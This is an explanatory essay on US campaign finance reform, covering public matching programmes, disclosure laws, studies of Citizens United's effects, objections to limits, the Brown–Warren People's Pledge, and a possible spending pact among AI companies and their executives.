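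Public matching aims to make small donations worth more without restricting large donors. In New York State's programme, the state adds $6 for every dollar that a resident gives a participating candidate for governor, on gifts of up to $250, so a $250 gift brings the candidate $1,750. For legislative candidates, the rate is higher on the smallest local gifts, so $50 from a voter in the district brings in another $600.

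*Buckley* upheld public funding as long as candidates may refuse it. The main restriction came in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly funded candidates extra money whenever an opponent or outside group outspent them. The Court thought this penalised the other side for speaking. A state can therefore give candidates a fixed grant or match the donations they raise, but it cannot promise them an extra dollar for every dollar a super PAC spends against them.

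New York opened its public financing programme to statewide candidates for the first time in 2026, and three Maryland counties had new programmes for the same cycle, according to Massoglia. Seattle gives each eligible resident four $25 vouchers to pass to local candidates, and its voters renewed the scheme in August 2025 by 19 points. *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (2022), by Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen, compared Seattle with other cities and estimated that the vouchers raised the number of donors by 350%, total contributions by 53% and the number of candidates by 86%. Private gifts seemed to fall, but that estimate was imprecise. Participation grew substantially, but total money in the elections also rose. Congressional races have no matching programme. The House passed one in 2021, but the Senate did not.

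Disclosure has the strongest legal footing, since eight justices endorsed it in *Citizens United*. Democrats in Congress have proposed the DISCLOSE Act repeatedly since 2010. It would require any group that spends more than $10,000 on an election to name everyone who gave it $10,000 or more, and would trace transfers between groups. It failed in the Senate on a 49–49 vote in September 2022. Arizona's voters adopted a state version that year, which covers donors of more than $5,000.

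Courts have limited the donor disclosure that states can require. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' large donors, because the state rarely used them and exposure might deter people from giving. A judge in Maine also struck down a state rule that made super PACs report every contributor's total, however small.

A law like the DISCLOSE Act would affect the AI networks mainly through their nonprofits, Public First Action and Build American AI. Both could avoid much of it by running only issue ads. Naming donors also wouldn't reveal who receives a super PAC's money, which is the question with the Delaware companies.

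### What happened in the states after 2010

*Citizens United* created something like an experiment. Before the ruling, 23 states banned companies from spending independently on state elections. The ruling removed those bans and changed little in the other states. Researchers can therefore measure how election results shifted in the 23 states and subtract the shift in the others, which removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country, such as the national swing to Republicans in 2010.

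*The Business of American Democracy* (2016), by Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams, found that the *Citizens United* ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states. In a 100-seat chamber, 4 points means about four more Republicans, enough to change control if the chamber is closely divided.

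The method works only if the two groups of states would otherwise have followed parallel trends. That is doubtful here, because Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin all had bans, and Republicans might have gained more than average there in 2010 anyway. Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner's *The Effects of Campaign Finance Spending Bans on Electoral Outcomes* (2014) examines earlier decades, when states adopted bans at different times, and finds little effect on which party won or how incumbents fared. But its data mostly predate super PACs, so the bans may have had less spending to stop.

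Evidence on policy is thinner still. *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023), by Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah Robinson, used the same 23 states and found no meaningful effect on tax rates, tax breaks for particular companies or tax revenue ten years after the ruling. Nearly every company cares about taxes, so the result should surprise anyone who thinks corporate money routinely buys laws. It does not settle whether that money affects AI laws, because a few AI companies care intensely about rules that most voters have never heard of. No comparable study of AI legislation exists yet.

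### Objections to reform

Opponents say these laws silence people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) describes Hawaii's Act 11 as a sweeping ban on political speech that covers nonprofits and trade associations as well as businesses. Liberals as well as conservatives have raised legal objections to the law, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Lines Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026). An environmental group or a civil rights organisation is usually a corporation too, and people join it because they cannot afford to advertise alone. Montana's law would stop such a group from buying even one advertisement about a candidate but would still let a billionaire buy hundreds.

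Supporters reply that members could still give through a PAC, and that *Citizens United* rested on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. In *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution*, the watchdog group CREW told the Hawaii court that the safeguards the justices expected to check corporate spending have failed. The justices had assumed that voters would know who was paying, but groups that do not name their donors spent a record $1.9 billion in the 2024 election, by Massoglia's count. This is a good argument for disclosure but a weaker one for banning a group's speech altogether, since making the group name its donors would answer the complaint.

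Another objection is that limits protect incumbents. Sitting members are already well known, while a challenger may need a few rich supporters to get started. Eugene McCarthy's 1968 campaign against President Lyndon Johnson relied on a handful of rich donors. But Thomas Stratmann and Francisco Aparicio-Castillo found in *Competition Policy for Elections* (2006) that limits on individual gifts had made state legislative races closer, perhaps because incumbents were better at raising large sums. The effect probably depends on how low the limit is. A cap on super PAC gifts would have affected both sides of the Bores race, but Bores, the lesser-known candidate, had more outside help to lose.

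The objection with the most history behind it is that limiting one channel for political money pushes the money into another. In 2002 Congress stopped national parties from taking unlimited gifts, and large donors turned to outside groups, which voters find harder to hold responsible. Removing a limit may reverse that shift. Greenwood (2026), in *What SCOTUS's Campaign Finance Ruling Means for Parties*, expects that the *NRSC* decision could move the bulk of political spending from super PACs to parties. Skadden, in *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), is more cautious and thinks super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups will stay popular.

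Reformers can accept that donors will find other ways to spend their money and still want limits, because each alternative has drawbacks for the donor. A donor who has to run his own advertisements loses the super PAC's staff and has to put his name on the screen. But donors' ability to shift their money is a reason not to limit one channel while leaving a more secretive one open. If Congress capped gifts to super PACs without passing a disclosure law, some of Leading the Future's money would probably move to its nonprofit.

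### Agreements instead of laws

The First Amendment restrains the government, so candidates and companies can promise to spend less without a court's approval. At least 100 members of the incoming Congress have already promised to refuse corporate PAC money, according to figures from the campaign group End Citizens United cited in TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). The promise does not cover super PACs, and politicians who make it give up little money because the law already caps what a corporate PAC can give.

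In January 2012, Scott Brown, the Republican incumbent in the Massachusetts Senate race, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, signed the People's Pledge. If an outside group ran a television, radio or online advertisement that helped one of them, that candidate's campaign had to pay half the cost of the advertisement to a charity chosen by the other. The pledge did not cover mail, phone calls or canvassing.

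The pledge did not bind the outside groups but worked by penalizing the candidate they helped. A group that spent $1 million to help Brown would cost his campaign $500,000, and with gifts then capped at $2,500 per election, he would need at least 200 donors to replace it. The group's spending would still have left him better off financially, unless a dollar he controlled was worth two that he did not. The embarrassment of making him pay probably deterred groups as much as the penalty did. Brown's campaign had to pay early in the race after two groups advertised, but only tens of thousands of dollars.

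In *A Plea for a Pledge* (2013), Common Cause, which campaigns for tighter rules, compared the Massachusetts race with other close Senate contests that year. Outside groups accounted for 9% of spending in Massachusetts, against 47% in Ohio, 62% in Virginia and 64% in Wisconsin. The difference is very large, though four races are too few to prove that the pledge caused it. The pledge did not take money out of the race, as Brown and Warren still spent more than $70 million between them. It has also been hard to repeat. When Brown ran in New Hampshire in 2014, he declined the same terms when his opponent, Jeanne Shaheen, proposed them.

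AI companies could sign a pact of their own, which would give Altman the equal standard he asked for in June. A pact limited to company gifts to super PACs would change nothing at OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither is known to have made any. It would have to cover:

- the personal money of founders and senior executives, where most of the election spending connected with the two companies came from
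- gifts to 501(c)(4) nonprofits, including gifts like Anthropic's with conditions attached
- state ballot measures, such as the one OpenAI paid for in California
- other companies that the signatories control, so that a firm like Tools for Humanity could not give in their place

Executives would have to sign any agreement on their own behalf. It could not cover ordinary employees, because California law forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities. Anthropic would keep an advantage in employee donations, since its staff gave candidates almost three times as much as OpenAI's did.

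Gifts to super PACs would be fairly easy to check, but FEC reports can arrive after the vote, so signatories would have to announce their gifts within a day or two. Gifts to nonprofits would be harder to check. Brad Carson of Public First has said that its nonprofit received money from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but outsiders can't verify this. Each signatory could let an independent accountant inspect its payments and those of its executives, and the accountant could report only whether they had kept the agreement. An executive could still cheat by using an account the accountant never saw.

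A fine would not deter much, because half of $25 million is a minor expense for OpenAI, though it would be a serious loss to a Senate campaign. A better penalty would be that as soon as one signatory broke its promise, the others would be released from theirs. That would give each company the assurance it needs to hold back, provided it expected the others to spend if it cheated.

The Massachusetts pledge bound the candidates who benefited from outside spending, so it worked against every outside group without needing any group's agreement. A pact among donors would bind only those who joined. One between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Innovation Council Action, which would have little reason to join.

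Candidates could sign pledges aimed at AI money instead, but the Massachusetts terms suit a race between two people. In New York's 12th district, Leading the Future attacked Bores without supporting another candidate, so it is unclear whether Lasher or Schlossberg should have paid for the attacks. Bores would have owed a charity about $9.5 million, half of the $19 million his allies spent, which is far more than a House campaign can usually afford.

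No AI company is known to have proposed a pact. A pact could not cover money already donated, such as the $20 million that Leading the Future still had.
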